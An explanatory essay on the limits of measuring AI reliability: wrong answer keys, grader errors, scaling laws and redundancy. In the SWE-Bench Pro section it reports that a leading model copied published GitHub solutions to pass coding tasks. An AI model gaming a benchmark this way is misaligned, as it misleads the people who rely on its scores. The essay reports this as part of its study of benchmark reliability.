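METR warns against reading its time horizons as the length of job that people can safely delegate. In an earlier study, it found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software tasks. Its November update added tasks that require judgement, and METR's staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks that staff at the research group Epoch AI actually do, and none met the standard Epoch expects of employees.

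## Wrong answer keys and annotator disagreement as limits on measurement

Faulty tasks are one reason METR publishes no 99% horizon. Any test scored against an answer key has the same problem, because the people who write the key make mistakes, which researchers call label noise. If 3% of the reference answers are wrong, a perfect system scores about 97%, so the test can't measure accuracy above about 1.5 nines.

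### How label noise hides the error rate

Let e be a system's true error rate and r the share of reference answers that are wrong. Suppose the system's mistakes are independent of the key's, and each question has two possible answers. The test then marks the system wrong when exactly one of them is wrong:

measured error = e(1 − r) + r(1 − e) = e + r − 2er

If there are many possible answers, the system and the key will rarely give the same wrong one, and the measured error is closer to e + r − er. When e and r are small, both formulas give roughly e + r. The table uses the first formula with r = 3%.

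| True error | True nines | Measured error | Apparent nines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3.0 | 3.1% | 1.5 |
| 1% | 2.0 | 3.9% | 1.4 |
| 10% | 1.0 | 12.4% | 0.9 |

A measured error of 3.9% could come from a system with 1% error and an answer key with 3% error, or from a system with 0.1% error and a key with 3.8% error. Nobody can tell which without checking the labels. Giving two systems the same test shows which is better, but not by what factor. Measured errors of 3.1% and 3.9% mean true rates of 0.1% and 1% if the key's error rate is 3%, but 2.1% and 3% if it is 1%.

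The formula fails if the system has learned the labellers' mistakes, perhaps because the same people labelled its training data. Let q be the share of wrong reference answers that it reproduces, and let e now be its error rate on correctly labelled questions:

measured error = e(1 − r) + r(1 − q)

If 3% of the answers in a key are wrong, a system that reproduces all of those errors and makes no others scores 100%, although 3% of its answers are wrong. A system that answers every question correctly scores 97% and ranks below it.

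### Ten test sets and the relabelling of ImageNet

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, estimated how many labels were wrong in ten widely used image, text and audio datasets. For each dataset, they flagged labels that looked wrong by using a network's predictions on examples it had not trained on. Five crowd workers then checked each flagged example, or a sample of them in the two largest datasets. A label counted as wrong if fewer than three workers agreed with it.

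The workers confirmed about half of the flags. On average, at least 3.3% of the labels in a dataset were wrong. The rate ranged from 0.15% for the handwritten digits in MNIST to 10.1% for the sketches in QuickDraw, so a perfect system would score 2.8 nines on MNIST and 1.0 on QuickDraw.

These are minimum rates, because the workers saw only flagged examples. In ImageNet, a set of 50,000 test photographs in 1,000 classes, the workers confirmed errors in 5.8% of the labels. Experts then checked a random sample of the unflagged photographs and found faults in 16% of them, which raised the estimated error rate to about 20%.

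For *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026), trained annotators relabelled all 50,000 photographs. About 12% of the original labels were wrong, and a third of the photographs showed objects from more than one class. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, compared this relabelling with an earlier one and found that 11.1% of the original labels were wrong according to the newer one and 15.7% according to the older. The two relabellings agree on whether the original label is right for only 86% of the photographs, which implies that about 6% of the original labels are wrong according to both.

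The new labels also provide evidence that networks learn to reproduce errors in their training labels. EVA-02, a network trained with ImageNet's labels, has an error rate of 8.7% by the old labels and 8.6% by the new ones, leaving out photographs that show none of the classes. If its errors were independent of the errors in the old labels, its rate by those labels would be about 16%. The scores that Volkov and colleagues report imply that EVA-02 gave the old label for at least a third of the photographs where the new annotators rejected it. Some of these old labels may have been right, since the annotators were not experts on subjects such as snakes. The accuracy of GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model, was 5.1 percentage points higher by the new labels than by the old ones.

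Northcutt and colleagues found that correcting the labels left the overall ranking of 34 ImageNet networks largely unchanged, but the ranking changed drastically on the mislabelled photographs alone. Scored on the corrected labels for those photographs, NASNet fell from first place to 29th, and the much smaller ResNet-18 rose from last to first. The suggested corrections came from a ResNet-50, which may have favoured similar networks. Still, a test set with more label noise could lead researchers to choose the wrong network. They calculated that ResNet-18 would overtake ResNet-50 if the share of mislabelled photographs rose from 2.9% to about 9%.

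As systems improve, wrong labels make up a larger share of their apparent failures. Guo found that 61% of the photographs misclassified by all 66 ImageNet-trained classifiers were mislabelled. This is a serious problem for benchmarks made from questions that earlier models failed. ImageNet-Hard, one such benchmark, took some of its photographs from ImageNet, and 32% of those have no correct label. The share was only about 10% in ImageNet-A, where people picked out clear photographs after the models had failed.

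### Faulty answers in exams for language models

Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, had 14 experts check 100 questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects. They estimate that 6.5% of MMLU questions are faulty, because the key is wrong, the wording is unclear, or there is no correct option or more than one. In virology, 57% of the checked questions were faulty. Without those questions, Llama 3.1 405B rose from 16th place in the subject to joint first. On faulty questions in law and formal logic, models matched the official answers about as often as on sound ones, or more often, which suggests that they had memorised some of the key.

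Harder exams can have less accurate answer keys, because fewer people are able to check them. Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 expert-level questions. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) approved only 668 unchanged, revised 1,143 and could not settle the other 689. Eight models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on the verified version. Not every revision corrected a wrong answer, since the reviewers also repaired questions and explanations.

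In a smaller review, *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) examined 99 physics questions from the exam and found 16 whose reference answer was incorrect or physically impossible. That is 16%, or 0.8 nines, with a 95% interval of roughly 10% to 25%. They chose questions that need several steps of reasoning, so the rate may differ for the rest of the exam.

### Errors by automatic graders

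A scoring program can make mistakes even when the answer key is perfect. *Same Outputs, Different Scores* (Hasan and Lwowski, 2026) examines how multiple-choice benchmarks score replies that don't clearly name an option. In a test of industrial inspection, a model had to say whether a part was defective and replied, "The object is a nail." The official program picks the option whose spelling is closest to the reply, so it counted this as "Yes", which happened to be correct.

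Two of the five models in that test often gave unclear replies. Their accuracy was 21 and 22 percentage points higher under the official rule than under a rule that marks such replies wrong. The choice of rule made no difference for the other three models. The stricter rule was sometimes unfair, because it also rejected correct answers given in words instead of as a letter.

Programs grade coding tasks by running hidden tests on the submitted code. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI abandoned that popular benchmark and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. It withdrew the recommendation in July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken. Some hidden tests reject working code because it lacks a detail that wasn't in the instructions, and others pass incomplete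 code.

Models had already reached 80.3% on SWE-Bench Pro. If every broken task rejected correct work, a system could score only about 70% without cheating. Lenient tests explain part of the difference, and copying may explain more. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports that one leading model copied published solutions from the code-hosting site GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of them.

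Language models used as graders can pass on errors from the answer key. Yeadon and colleagues asked seven models to look for mistakes in worked physics solutions and gave them the correct final answer. When the researchers supplied a false answer instead, the models flagged sound solutions 58 percentage points more often. In 83% of the newly flagged cases, they marked a step in the middle of the reasoning as wrong. The models flagged faulty solutions 66 percentage points less often when the false answer matched the solution's conclusion.

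### Cases where competent people disagree

Sometimes an answer differs from the key and both are defensible. The answer to one of the physics questions depends on the maximum number of load cycles assumed in a fatigue calculation. The key uses ten million, but one million is equally standard, so further checking could not show that only one answer is right.

Ambiguity accounts for much of ImageNet's apparent label noise. More than half of the unflagged photographs whose labels experts judged faulty showed both the labelled object and another object that was also a correct answer. Excluding these photographs lowers the share of faulty labels in the unflagged sample from 16% to about 7%.

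Researchers often measure agreement between annotators with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. When Gema and colleagues compared judgements of whether MMLU questions were faulty, kappa was 1.0 in formal logic but 0.67 in virology and 0.64 in human sexuality. Agreement also depends on how fine the judgement is. In a pilot study by Yeadon and colleagues, pairs of annotators agreed 93% of the time on whether a solution's final answer was correct, 86% on whether the solution contained an error, and only 43% on which step was the first wrong one.

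Speech transcripts have a similar limit. On the Switchboard telephone calls, even professional transcribers differed from the reference transcript on 5% to 6% of words. Some of these differences are the transcribers' mistakes, some are errors in the reference, and some come from mumbled words that careful listeners hear differently. Word error rate doesn't separate them. A system with a 5% error rate on Switchboard (1.3 nines) may therefore be more accurate than that, but it's impossible to tell from the score by how much.

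In radiology, there is often no definite answer to whether a faint shadow justifies more tests, even though a woman either has cancer or does not. Of the 252 cancers found in the AITIC trial, only 174 (69%) were detected in readings both with and without AI. An answer key based on the readings without AI would have missed 54 of the 252 cancers (21%). Cancers that the AI-supported process had correctly found would then have counted as false alarms.

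A benchmark can accept several answers to an ambiguous question or leave the question out. Leaving out ambiguous questions gives a fair measure of performance on clear cases but no information about unclear ones, which doctors and lawyers still have to handle.

### Measuring below the floor

Measuring error rates below the label noise takes the least work when experts check only the answers marked wrong. Suppose a test has 10,000 questions with many possible answers, and 3% of its key is wrong. A system with 0.1% error will have about 310 apparent failures, of which 10 are real. One with 1% error will have about 400, of which 100 are real. Checking a few hundred answers is therefore enough to tell these systems apart.

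The experts also make mistakes. If they uphold 5% of the 300 wrong reference answers, they add 15 false failures, and even a perfect system would have a measured error of:

0.03 × 0.05 = 0.0015, or 2.8 nines

Experts should also check a random sample of the answers marked right, because a system that copies a wrong key will pass.

Models can help find faulty keys. For *Beyond Accuracy*, McGee, Smith and Cabrera (2026) reviewed the exam questions that at most one of 15 models had answered correctly, and found two wrong keys among the 25 multiple-choice questions of a high-school statistics exam. But this way of choosing what to check can favour the models. For *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026), models picked out suspicious labels in a set of 4,917, and human experts decided which to change. On the 211 changed labels, GPT-5.5 gained 190 correct answers and lost 5. The paper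 notes that GPT-5.5 can't have memorised labels that didn't exist when it was trained, but the experts mostly reviewed labels that models disputed, so the changes were likely to raise models' scores.

In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) used a similar process to build "platinum" benchmarks, on which a perfect score should be possible. They gave questions from 15 older benchmarks to several models and inspected every question that any model got wrong. They corrected errors in the answer keys and removed unclear questions, which left 3,000 of the original 3,662. On most of the original benchmarks, more than half of the models' apparent errors came from faulty questions or keys.

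Models still made real errors on very easy questions. In one question, someone stirred coffee with a pen and it "got full of ink". Several leading models of the time could not say whether "it" meant the pen or the coffee. When asked which of two events happened second, three models named the first one more than 85% of the time. The best model, OpenAI's o1, made 23 errors on the 3,000 questions, or 2.1 nines of reliability. These models date from January 2025 or earlier, so current ones would probably do better.

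More recently, Dan and colleagues repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, with 23 engineers spending 404 hours on the review. After an engineer corrected a task's instructions, a second engineer had to solve the task from the new text alone. The best system, Claude Opus 5, then failed 4 of the remaining 642 tasks, a reliability of 2.2 nines (95% interval 1.8 to 2.7). At least one system solved each task, so none was impossible. The result may slightly favour Claude Opus 5, because its failures had helped the reviewers find faulty tasks.

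The rule of three also limits what anyone can claim about a cleaned key. For *VeRA* (2026), experts audited 209 mathematics questions that a program had generated from existing problems, and found no errors. The key's error rate could still be as high as 1.4%, or 2.0% if each group of related questions counts as one. Auditors can also introduce mistakes. Vendrow and colleagues compared 100 of their labels with those from the MMLU audit and found one correct answer that an expert in that audit had changed to a wrong one.

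Real-world outcomes, such as crashes or later cancer diagnoses, can show many more nines than answer keys can. A wrong key counts correct answers as failures, which adds a fixed amount to the measured error however good the system is. Unreported crashes hide a share of the real failures. For example, leaving out the injury crashes that drivers don't report to police changes the rate by less than 0.2 nines at any level of safety. But outcomes are slow to collect, and a rare failure may harm somebody before it appears in the data.

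The table lists the most nines each method could show. The last four rows apply the rule of three to a test of the stated size with no failures, and the rows for cleaned benchmarks assume the key has no remaining errors.

| Method | Example | Limit | Most nines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original key | ImageNet | 6% to 20% of labels wrong | 0.7 to 1.2 per image |
| Original key | Average of ten test sets | 3.3% of labels wrong | 1.5 per example |
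| Experts check apparent failures | Invented test above | 5% of wrong answers upheld | 2.8 per question |
| Cleaned benchmark | SWE-Bench Pro V2 | 642 tasks | 2.3 per task |
| Cleaned benchmark | Platinum benchmarks | 3,000 questions | 3.0 per question |
| Later diagnoses | AI group of the MASAI trial | 53,043 women | 4.2 per woman |
| Crashes | Waymo | 271.3 million miles | 8.0 per mile |

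## How error falls with time, scale and data

Long records of progress mostly come from tests with ordinary answer keys, so they cover error rates only down to a little below 1%. One of the best comes from ImageNet. From 2010 to 2017, teams competed to sort its photographs into 1,000 classes. Many photographs show several objects, so a program could give five labels for each. The top-5 error is the share of photographs for which none of the five matched the official label. The winners' results up to 2014 come from *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) and the later ones from *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026).

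| Year | Winner | Top-5 error | Nines per photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC and partners | 28.2% | 0.55 |
| 2011 | Xerox | 25.8% | 0.59 |
| 2012 | AlexNet | 16.4% | 0.79 |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% | 0.93 |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.7% | 1.17 |
| 2015 | ResNet | 3.57% | 1.45 |
| 2017 | SENet | 2.25% | 1.65 |

Measured in nines, where each nine is a tenfold cut in error, the winning entries in the ImageNet contest barely improved until 2011, gained about 0.21 nines a year until 2015, and then gained 0.10 a year. The largest gain came in 2015. A chart of accuracy seems to show progress slowing after 2012, because accuracy rose by 4.7 percentage points in 2013 and only 3.1 in 2015. Error took about six years to fall by the first factor of ten, from 28.2% to 2.8%. The contest ended in 2017, before a second tenfold fall, when the winner's error was already less than half the roughly 5%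 of a trained person.

The jump in 2012 came from a new method, the deep convolutional network used in AlexNet. The runner-up, which used older techniques, had an error of 26.2%, or 0.2 nines worse. Training AlexNet on additional ImageNet photographs reduced its error by only another 0.03 nines.

Researchers still use ImageNet, but they now usually report top-1 error, which counts only the program's first answer. *MAPS* (2026) reports a top-1 error of 43.5% for AlexNet and 15.9% for ConvNeXt-Base, a network from 2022. *ViT-5* (2026) reports 14.0% for a network trained only on ImageNet. The improvement was 0.44 nines in the first ten years and 0.06 in the next four. At the later pace, another nine would take about 70 years. *Xray-Visual Models* (2026) reports 10.7% for a network first trained on a much larger collection of images.

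Wrong labels probably explain much of this slowdown. Between 6% and 20% of ImageNet's labels are wrong, depending on who checks them, so a perfect classifier would have a top-1 error in that range. The best networks reached that range by 2017, at about 0.7 nines, and the best of 2026 are still in it. Further gains may come partly from learning the labellers' mistakes.

### Exams for language models

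Error on language benchmarks has fallen faster. When the multiple-choice exam MMLU appeared in 2020, OpenAI's GPT-3 got 56% of the questions wrong. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) reported an error rate of 32.5% for DeepMind's Chinchilla, and OpenAI's GPT-4 got 13.6% wrong in 2023. At this rate, a tenfold reduction in error takes about four years. Since about 6.5% of the questions are faulty, error can fall only about another 0.3 orders of magnitude from GPT-4's level.

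Error fell even faster on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. The best system got about 45% wrong when the set was released in late 2021, and GPT-4 got 8% wrong about a year and a half later. At that pace, error falls by a factor of ten in less than two years.

### How a scaling law works

Time matters mainly because developers use more data and computing power each year, and find better methods. A scaling law is a fitted formula for how error or loss falls as one of these inputs grows. For data, it usually has this form:

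error ≈ floor + a × D⁻ᵇ

Here D is the number of training examples, a is a constant for the task, and b determines how quickly the error falls. The floor is the error that would remain with unlimited data, including the errors caused by wrong labels. Subtracting the floor and taking logarithms gives:

log₁₀(error − floor) = log₁₀ a − b × log₁₀ D

This is a straight line on logarithmic axes, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains, though only over the range that researchers have tested. To cut the error above the floor to a tenth, log₁₀ D has to rise by 1/b, so:

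data needed for one more nine = 10^(1/b) times as much

If error is proportional to D^−b, where D is the amount of training data, then cutting error tenfold (adding one nine of accuracy) takes about 720 times the data at b = 0.35 and ten billion times at b = 0.1. Each further nine multiplies the data by the same factor, so two more nines at b = 0.35 take about 520,000 times the data.

These figures assume a floor of zero. Suppose instead that a network has an error of 10%, including a floor of 1 percentage point, and that b = 0.35. Reducing the error to 2% means cutting the other 9 points to 1, which takes about 530 times as much data. No amount of data would reduce the error to 1%, or two nines.

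### What the fits found

Hestness, Narang and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu measured b for several tasks in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017). They trained networks on slices of each dataset, roughly doubling the slice size each time, and looked for the best network size for each slice. The work took about 50 years of GPU time. The last column below is calculated from their exponents, assuming no floor.

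| Task and measure | b | Data for one more nine |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, top-5 error | 0.488 | 110 times |
| ImageNet, top-1 error | 0.309 | 1,700 times |
| Speech, errors per character | 0.299 | 2,200 times |
| German-English translation, errors per word piece | 0.128 | 65 million times |

Earlier theory had mostly suggested a b of 0.5 or 1, which would make each tenfold cut in error require 100 or 10 times the data. The two ImageNet rows describe the same networks and photographs but count errors differently, so the data needed for a tenfold cut also depends on what counts as an error.

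Hestness and colleagues found that better network designs lowered the line of error against training data without changing its slope. The ImageNet networks did little better than guessing with fewer than about 25 photographs per class, so the line starts only above that amount. Error had not reached its floor, the level where more data stops helping, on any of the real tasks.

For language models, researchers usually fit loss instead of error. Loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token (a word or piece of a word) that came next. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) reports exponents of 0.076 for the number of weights, 0.095 for data and 0.050 for computing power. Doubling the number of weights therefore lowers the loss by about 5%, and ten times the computing power lowers it by 11%. Kaplan and colleagues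 did not fit a floor, though they noted that the trend must flatten eventually.

Hoffmann and colleagues included a floor. They trained over 400 models and fitted:

loss = 1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28

N is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. These exponents are larger than Kaplan's partly because they describe only the loss above the floor. For ten times the computation, Kaplan and colleagues recommended making the model 5.5 times as large and using 1.8 times the data, while Hoffmann and colleagues recommended increasing both about 3.2 times. Hoffmann's team tested this by training Chinchilla with the same amount of computation as an earlier model, Gopher, but with a quarter of the weights and over four times the data. Chinchilla scored more than 7 percentage points higher than Gopher on MMLU.

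*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed the data from the colours of the points in a published chart and found that the formula fitted the data poorly. The original team confirmed that its fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding made the published version worse. The corrected formula has a floor of 1.82 and exponents of 0.35 for weights and 0.37 for data. Cutting the data term to a tenth takes about 540 times as much data with the corrected exponent, compared with 3,200 times with the original unrounded exponent.

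### From loss to errors on tasks

The corrected formula predicts a loss of about 1.97 for Chinchilla, only 0.16 above the floor, yet the model got almost a third of MMLU questions wrong. Evidently, a small change in loss can accompany a large change in task error. The floor on loss also doesn't limit how low task error can go, because a model can learn that 7 × 8 is 56 even if it can't always predict a stranger's next word.

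Researchers have had mixed success in predicting task error from loss. *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024) proposed a formula to predict average performance over many tasks. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined the 2024 paper's 46 tasks one by one and found smooth, predictable improvement in only 18 of them. On the others, as the loss fell, performance jumped suddenly, varied erratically, showed no trend or got worse at some point.

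Part of the difficulty is that loss depends on the text used to measure it. Lourie and colleagues showed that changing the test text could reverse which training data seemed better for a task. Loss on the task's correct answers is a better guide. *Loss-to-Loss Prediction* (2024) found that this loss had much the same relationship to task error whatever the model had trained on. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites evidence that ordinary training loss also tracks ability across model sizes and designs, as long as the training data stay the same.

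Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, left out loss altogether. At Apple, they trained models with up to 17 billion weights and fitted accuracy on 12 benchmarks directly to training compute:

−ln Q = A / C^α

Q is accuracy, rescaled on multiple-choice tests so that guessing scores zero, C is compute, and A and α are constants for each benchmark. When accuracy is close to 100%, −ln Q is almost equal to the error rate, so the formula becomes a power law in which error has no floor. Each additional nine of accuracy would then require multiplying compute by the same factor. Krajewski and colleagues assume that perfect accuracy is possible, but offer a version with a ceiling on accuracy for benchmarks with faulty questions.

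The formula's predictions were off by an average of 2.0 percentage points when tested on models with up to 6.7 times as much compute as those used to fit it. That is accurate enough to help plan a training run, but the error is as large as the whole gap between 98% and 100% accuracy, which is too large to predict whether the next model will be 99% or 99.99% accurate.

### What has beaten the simple law

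A scaling law describes how error changes as developers add more of the same data to the same method. Changing the method can greatly reduce the data needed. If the law's exponent b is 0.35, an improvement that halves the error has the same effect as using about seven times as much data, and if b is 0.1, about 1,000 times as much.

Better data selection is one such change. When Krajewski and colleagues trained models only on C4, a collection of general web text, the models did no better than chance on code and mathematics. Models trained on a mixture with 15% code and 10% mathematics improved steadily on both. Adding more web text would have been a very inefficient way to get the same improvement. Selection can also help because a network learns less and less from randomly chosen examples as it improves, but may still learn a lot from examples it gets wrong.

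Pretraining, or training first on a large and more general dataset, lets a network learn a task from fewer examples. Khan and colleagues trained their pedestrian detector first on other street scenes, which reduced its error on the Caltech benchmark by more than half an order of magnitude without any new Caltech images.

Newer language models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers train them to do this with reinforcement learning. The model attempts many problems, a program checks the answers, and training makes the reasoning that led to correct answers more likely. Each attempt creates new training data, so the supply of human text is less of a limit. On a 2024 American school mathematics contest, OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems, while o1, its first reasoning model, solved 74%. Together, the two changes added about 0.5 nines. The method works best where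 a program can check the answer, and legal advice is harder to check this way than arithmetic.

Error also falls with the number of tries a model gets at each problem. In the coding tests by Krajewski and colleagues, −ln(pass@k) fell as a power of k, where pass@k is the chance that at least one of k tries is correct. It fell faster for models with more training compute.

It is not clear whether any of these methods has changed the exponent. Hestness and colleagues had found nothing that did. If a new method cuts error by a constant factor but leaves the exponent the same, developers need less data to reach a given error rate, but they must still multiply their data by the same factor for each further tenfold cut in error.

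### The march of nines

Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, gives a simpler rule in Patel's interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. He calls progress a "march of nines" in which "every single nine is the same amount of work". A demonstration that works 90% of the time is only the first nine. He recalls a perfect ride in an early Waymo around 2014, six years before the company opened its driverless service to the public. From one perfect ride, by the exact form of the rule of three, we can conclude only with 95% confidence that the car fails on less than 95% of rides.

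The rule can be consistent with scaling laws if data and computing power grow exponentially. Under those laws, each nine needs hundreds of times more data than the one before. If a developer's data doubled every year and b were 0.35, each additional nine would take about 9.5 years.

The measured trends allow a rough test of whether each tenfold drop in error takes about the same time. The table includes the speech and face recognition records from earlier sections.

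| Test | Period | Error | Years per nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switchboard telephone calls, per word | 1996 to 2021 | 45% to 5.0% | 26 |
| ImageNet top-5, per photograph | 2010 to 2017 | 28.2% to 2.25% | 6 |
| Face searches, rank-one, per search | 2013 to 2018 | 4.1% to 0.23% | 4 |
| MMLU, per question | 2020 to 2023 | 56% to 13.6% | 4 |
| GSM8K, per problem | 2021 to 2023 | 45% to 8% | 2 |

Speaking from memory, Karpathy thinks Tesla gained two or three nines of reliability in five years, or about one every two years, but he doesn't give a denominator for the failure rate. METR's time horizons imply a faster pace. If an agent's failure rate stays constant during a task, as Ord first assumed, a doubling every 3.6 months means that failures per hour of human work fall tenfold in about a year.

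The pace also changes within a single task. Face searches improved by about 0.05 nines a year from 2010 to 2013, and by about 0.25 a year once developers adopted deep networks. ImageNet results improved fairly steadily from 2011 to 2015, but the amount of work grew. In 2013, 24 teams entered, more than in the previous three years combined, and 36 entered in 2014. So the trends support the rule only weakly. Of the five tests in the table, only face searches went beyond two nines, the range where the rule matters most for high-stakes uses.

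Butler and Finelli's software example suggests how the rule could be true and still understate the problem. Each additional nine of reliability took programmers only about two repairs, but it made failures ten times rarer, so testers had to wait ten times as long for the next one.

Patel makes the opposite objection, that later nines may now take less effort. Much of the work on self-driving went into basic perception and common sense, which today's pretrained models already have to some degree. Karpathy partly disagrees, because language models still make many mistakes and have gaps that developers must find and fill.

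### Why rare situations dominate what is left

Common situations appear often in training data, so a network learns them early. Most of its remaining errors are in situations that appear there rarely or never. In the invented example below, a network handles a type of situation correctly once it has been trained on a few cases of it.

| Share of all situations | Number of types | How often each type occurs | Examples needed | Error after learning them |
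|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | a few | very often | hundreds | 10% |
| 9% | 90 | 1 in 1,000 | thousands | 1% |
| 0.9% | 900 | 1 in 100,000 | hundreds of thousands | 0.1% |
| 0.09% | 9,000 | 1 in 10 million | tens of millions | 0.01% |

Each further nine of reliability in this example takes 100 times the data, because the situations the network must learn to reach it are 100 times rarer. This is a scaling law with exponent b = 0.5. If the situations were 720 times rarer, b would be 0.35. The exponent therefore measures how quickly the remaining situations become rarer.

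In this example, the march of nines would fail if engineers fixed one type at a time, because they would need 90 fixes for the second nine, 900 for the third and 9,000 for the fourth. The work per nine could stay constant only if each fix also taught the network to handle related types, about ten times as many as each fix for the previous nine did. Developers can speed up the work by searching their records for rare situations or simulating them, but they first have to know what to look for.

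### Data unlike the training set

Scaling laws usually describe loss on test data from the same source as the training data. Kaplan and colleagues trained their models on web pages linked from Reddit and also tested them on other text, such as books and Wikipedia. The loss on this other text was higher by a roughly constant amount at every model size, so it also fell as the models grew.

On the Caltech benchmark, Khan and colleagues' pedestrian detector missed 3.1% of pedestrians when trained on Caltech's images and 13.1% when trained only on EuroCity's, a loss of 0.6 nines. At b = 0.35, cutting the training data to about a sixtieth would cause the same loss, but adding more European images might not make up for it.

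Other losses are easier to repair. When Google's breast screening network flagged too many women on newer London mammograms, raising the threshold removed part of the excess without retraining.

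## What abstention, redundancy and human review add

Training a network to gain one more nine can take hundreds of times as much data. Engineers can instead leave the network as it is and add a check that catches some of its errors:

system error rate = network's error rate × share of its errors that the check misses

A network with two nines fails once in 100 cases. If a check catches 99% of those failures, the system has four nines. The check could be the network's own confidence, a second network or sensor, or a human reviewer. This works only if the system can do something safe when the check raises an alarm, such as stopping or asking a person. The check must also work well on cases that are hard for the network, or it will catch few failures.

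### Declining to answer

A system that can decline to answer is measured by its coverage (the share of cases it answers) and its error rate on those cases. Raising the confidence required to answer lowers coverage and usually lowers the error rate too. The breast screening software in the German PRAIM study, for example, tagged 57% of mammograms as normal and left the rest untagged.

On AA-Omniscience, counting only fully right or wrong answers, Gemini 4 Carbon had about 64% coverage and an 8% error rate (1.1 nines), while Claude Fable 5.1 had about 90% coverage and a 24% error rate (0.6 nines). There is only one data point per model, so these results don't show how either model's error rate would fall if it declined more often.

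Declining to answer can't remove errors that the system makes with full confidence. In the invented example below, a system makes 500 errors in 10,000 cases. Its 1,000 least confident answers include 400 of the errors, and the other 100 are spread evenly over the remaining 9,000 answers.

| Coverage | Cases answered | Wrong answers | Error rate | Nines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10,000 | 500 | 5% | 1.3 |
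| 90% | 9,000 | 100 | 1.1% | 2.0 |
| 50% | 5,000 | 56 | 1.1% | 2.0 |

Declining the first 10% of cases adds 0.7 nines, and declining another 40% adds nothing. Real systems can gain less. The most accurate agent in Princeton's reliability tests would gain almost nothing by declining cases, because it was barely more confident when it succeeded than when it failed.

### Two checks that miss the same cases

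Suppose two checks each miss a failure with probability p. If their misses are independent, both miss with probability p². If the misses have a correlation of r, then:

probability that both miss = p² + r p(1 − p)

For p = 0.01 and r = 0.3, this is 0.0001 + 0.00297 ≈ 0.3%, or 2.5 nines instead of four.

| Correlation r | Both miss, for p = 1% | Nines |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 4.0 |
| 0.01 | 0.02% | 3.7 |
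| 0.1 | 0.11% | 3.0 |
| 0.3 | 0.31% | 2.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.60% | 2.2 |
| 1 | 1% | 2.0 |

Improving both checks doesn't solve this, because once p is much smaller than r, the second check misses a fraction r of whatever the first one misses. At r = 0.3, the second check adds about half a nine.

*Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) measured the error correlation r for pairs of small image networks. On handwritten letters, r was 0.71 for two networks trained on the same images and 0.58 for two trained on separate images. Using different network designs made almost no difference to r. Each network trained on separate images got about 10% of the letters wrong. If their errors were independent, both would fail on 1.1% of letters, but at r = 0.58 both fail on about 6.5%.

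The correlation was highest where the networks were most confident. In the eighth of letters with the least uncertainty, r was 1.0, so whenever one network was wrong, the other was too. In the most uncertain eighth it was about 0.27. A second network may therefore be least useful against the confident errors that abstention leaves behind. (Some of these may be faults in the answer key, since a wrong label counts against both networks.)

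Training the networks to make different mistakes brought r below 0.3, but average accuracy fell from 91% to about 72%. Giving networks different inputs helped more, with an average r of 0.24 for five networks that each received a view of a three-dimensional digit from a different angle.

### Programs written separately

Software engineers had the same hope for running several separately written versions of an ordinary program and taking a majority vote. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson tested whether such versions fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simple anti-missile system. Each program had to pass 200 acceptance tests. In 1984, the researchers ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference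 program.

Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 cases, about ten times the 126 expected if they failed independently. In two of those cases, eight failed.

Redundancy still helped a lot. From the published counts, an average program failed about 700 times in a million cases (3.2 nines), and an average pair failed together about 13 times (4.9 nines). If the programs had failed independently, a pair would have had 6.4 nines. A vote among three programs would have had about 4.4 nines, if any two failures on the same case defeat the vote.

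About half of the faults involved more than one program, and these shared faults seem to have come from the difficulty of the problem. Four programmers assumed they could compare the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which fails in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Others overlooked one of the two ways three points can form a straight line. Knight and Leveson caution that they tested only one small application, and that their result doesn't make the method useless.

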